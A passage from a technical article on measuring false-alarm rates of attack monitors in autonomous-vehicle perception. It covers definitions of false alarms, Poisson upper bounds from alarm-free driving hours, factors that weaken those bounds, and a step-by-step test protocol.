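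*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader definition, counting an alarm as correct whenever a detected box matches no real object or a real object has no box, whether an attacker or the detector caused the error. In the paper's setting, vehicles share LiDAR data to see around obstacles, and one malicious vehicle can send false data to the others. As a defence, each vehicle also shares a map of which areas are free, occupied or unknown. The monitor raises an alarm if a detected object lies in free space or if an occupied area has no detected object.

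By this definition, the false-positive rate was 2.0% to 5.6% across the main attacks in simulation. Most of the remaining false alarms came from boxes that overlapped a real object by less than half. The definition counts these boxes as normal, but some could be wrong enough to affect driving.

The broader definition also changes the detection rate. The monitor caught more than 80% of the attacks that removed an object, but its detection rate for all missing objects was only about 40%, mainly because the detector naturally missed many distant objects beyond the range of the shared maps. Each of these counted as a failure of the monitor.

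The definition of a false alarm can change whether a monitor is judged acceptable. For the flicker check by Kang and colleagues, 100% of alarms are false if only attacks count as valid causes, but only 4% are false if detector errors count too.

A team should define a false alarm according to the response it triggers. If an alarm makes the vehicle slow down, it is false when the vehicle had no reason to slow down. An alarm for a missed pedestrian on the planned path is useful whatever caused the miss. One caused by flickering detections of a parked car 80 metres away on a side street is false, even though the detector did fail. If the response is to ignore a sensor or alert a security team, alarms caused by natural faults have to count as false, because that response would be wrong.

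The broader definition also eases the base-rate problem. An operator who finds a real perception failure in one of every three alarms has a reason to keep checking them, even if years pass without an attack. But the crash budgets above need recalculating, because the response now prevents crashes caused by natural failures as well as by attacks.

A team can report both counts from the same recordings. For the security count, the recordings only have to be free of attacks. For the safety count, someone also has to check what was really in the scene at each alarm, which is much less work than labelling every frame.

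### How many alarm-free hours prove a rate

Even a monitor that raises no alarms during a test may raise some later. If alarms occur independently at an average of r an hour, the chance of none in T hours is:

P(no alarms) = e^(−rT)

If the true alarm rate is r, the chance of no alarms in a test of length T falls to 5% when rT = ln 20, or about 3. A rate above 3/T would therefore produce a test with no alarms less than 5% of the time, so 3/T is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

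| Driving with no alarms | Hours | 95% upper bound, alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 nuScenes scenes | 5.6 | 0.54 |
| A test as long as the PhySense road drives | 8.6 | 0.35 |
| BDD100K training and validation tracking videos | 17.8 | 0.17 |
| All four public datasets from the first section | 34 | 0.09 |
| A test for one alarm per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 0.001 |

The public datasets are long enough to support the budget for remote review and almost long enough for the crash-based budget for slowing down, which needs 35 hours. They are far too short for emergency braking, where supporting a budget of one false alarm per 1,650 hours takes about 5,000 alarm-free hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving 10 hours a day would record that many hours in five days.

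The same bound applies to published rates of zero. PhySense raised no false alarms on 5,212 KITTI sequences, but its true rate could still be as high as 3/5,212, or 0.058% per sequence. At 7,300 objects an hour, that would be about four false alarms an hour.

A longer test can also succeed with a few alarms. The 3 in 3/T becomes 4.7 for one alarm, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. With three alarms, a team needs about 7,800 hours to prove a rate below one per 1,000 hours.

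The longer test is often the better choice because a good monitor can easily fail the shorter one. A monitor whose true rate is one alarm per 3,000 hours, three times better than the target, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 hours without an alarm, but about a 74% chance of raising three or fewer in 7,800 hours. The team has to choose the test length and the permitted number of alarms in advance, because driving until the result looks good makes the bound meaningless.

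### What weakens the bound

An alarm-free test is weaker evidence of a low alarm rate when alarms are clustered. Suppose a monitor averages one false alarm an hour, but the alarms come in bursts of 20, one burst every 20 hours. The chance of no alarms in the 5.6 hours of nuScenes is then 76%, compared with 0.4% if alarms were independent. An alarm-free run shows only that there are fewer than 0.54 bursts an hour, which could still mean almost 11 alarms an hour. Counting each burst as one incident makes the calculation valid again, but it then bounds the rate of incidents rather than individual alarms.

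Driving conditions cluster as well. If rain at night makes up 5% of a 3,000-hour test, or 150 hours, the bound for those conditions is only one alarm per 50 hours.

**Tuning on the test data.** A team that tries many settings on the same recordings will probably find one that happens to raise no alarms. If 20 settings each have a 5% chance of passing by luck and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Settings tested on the same video give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but nobody knows by how much. The safest solution is to test the chosen setting on new recordings. Otherwise, the bound for the best of m settings is:

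ln(m/0.05) / T

For 20 settings this is about 6/T, so the team needs twice as much driving.

The bound applies only to driving like that in the test. The busy scenes in nuScenes probably overstate the alarm rate on ordinary roads, while leaving out difficult objects understates it. The PercepGuard test used only about 4% of the objects in BDD100K, which would be equivalent to about 0.7 hours of full traffic. Even if the test had produced no alarms, the bound would be 4.4 alarms an hour instead of 0.17.

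A persistence rule that waits 7.3 seconds cannot fire in the first 7.3 seconds of each 20-second nuScenes scene, so only 3.5 of the dataset's 5.6 hours would test it. This raises the bound from 0.54 to 0.85 alarms an hour. Continuous recordings avoid this problem.

A test result applies only to the versions of the detector, tracker and monitor that were tested. NHTSA found that some of the Tesla complaint and field data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. A new detector can likewise change the natural fault rate, even if the monitor stays the same.

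### A short test protocol

1. Write down what the vehicle does after an alarm, what counts as a false alarm and the highest acceptable rate. Choose the number of test hours and permitted alarms from that rate.
2. Record continuous, unselected driving with the vehicle's own sensors, on the roads and in the weather where it will operate. Keep the recordings free of staged attacks.
3. Divide the recordings by day and route, so that neighbouring minutes of the same drive never end up on both sides. Tune the monitor on one part and then freeze all its settings.
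4. Run the detector, tracker and monitor together on the other part, at the frame rate used in the vehicle. Include every object the monitor would check on the road.
5. Merge alarms that belong to one event, using a rule chosen before the test. Report the number of incidents, the total time in alarm and the worst 10 minutes.
6. Calculate the upper bound for all the driving and separately for dense traffic, night, rain and any other condition that raised the fault rate during tuning.
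7. With the same frozen settings, search in simulation for the most harmful attack that causes no alarm. Urbina and colleagues recommend this division of work, because real data give the most reliable false-alarm counts and simulation allows attacks that would be dangerous on real equipment.
8. Let the monitor run in the fleet with its response switched off until the hours support the budget for that response. Start with logging, then slowing down, and enable emergency braking last. After a change to the perception software, repeat the test before switching the response back on.
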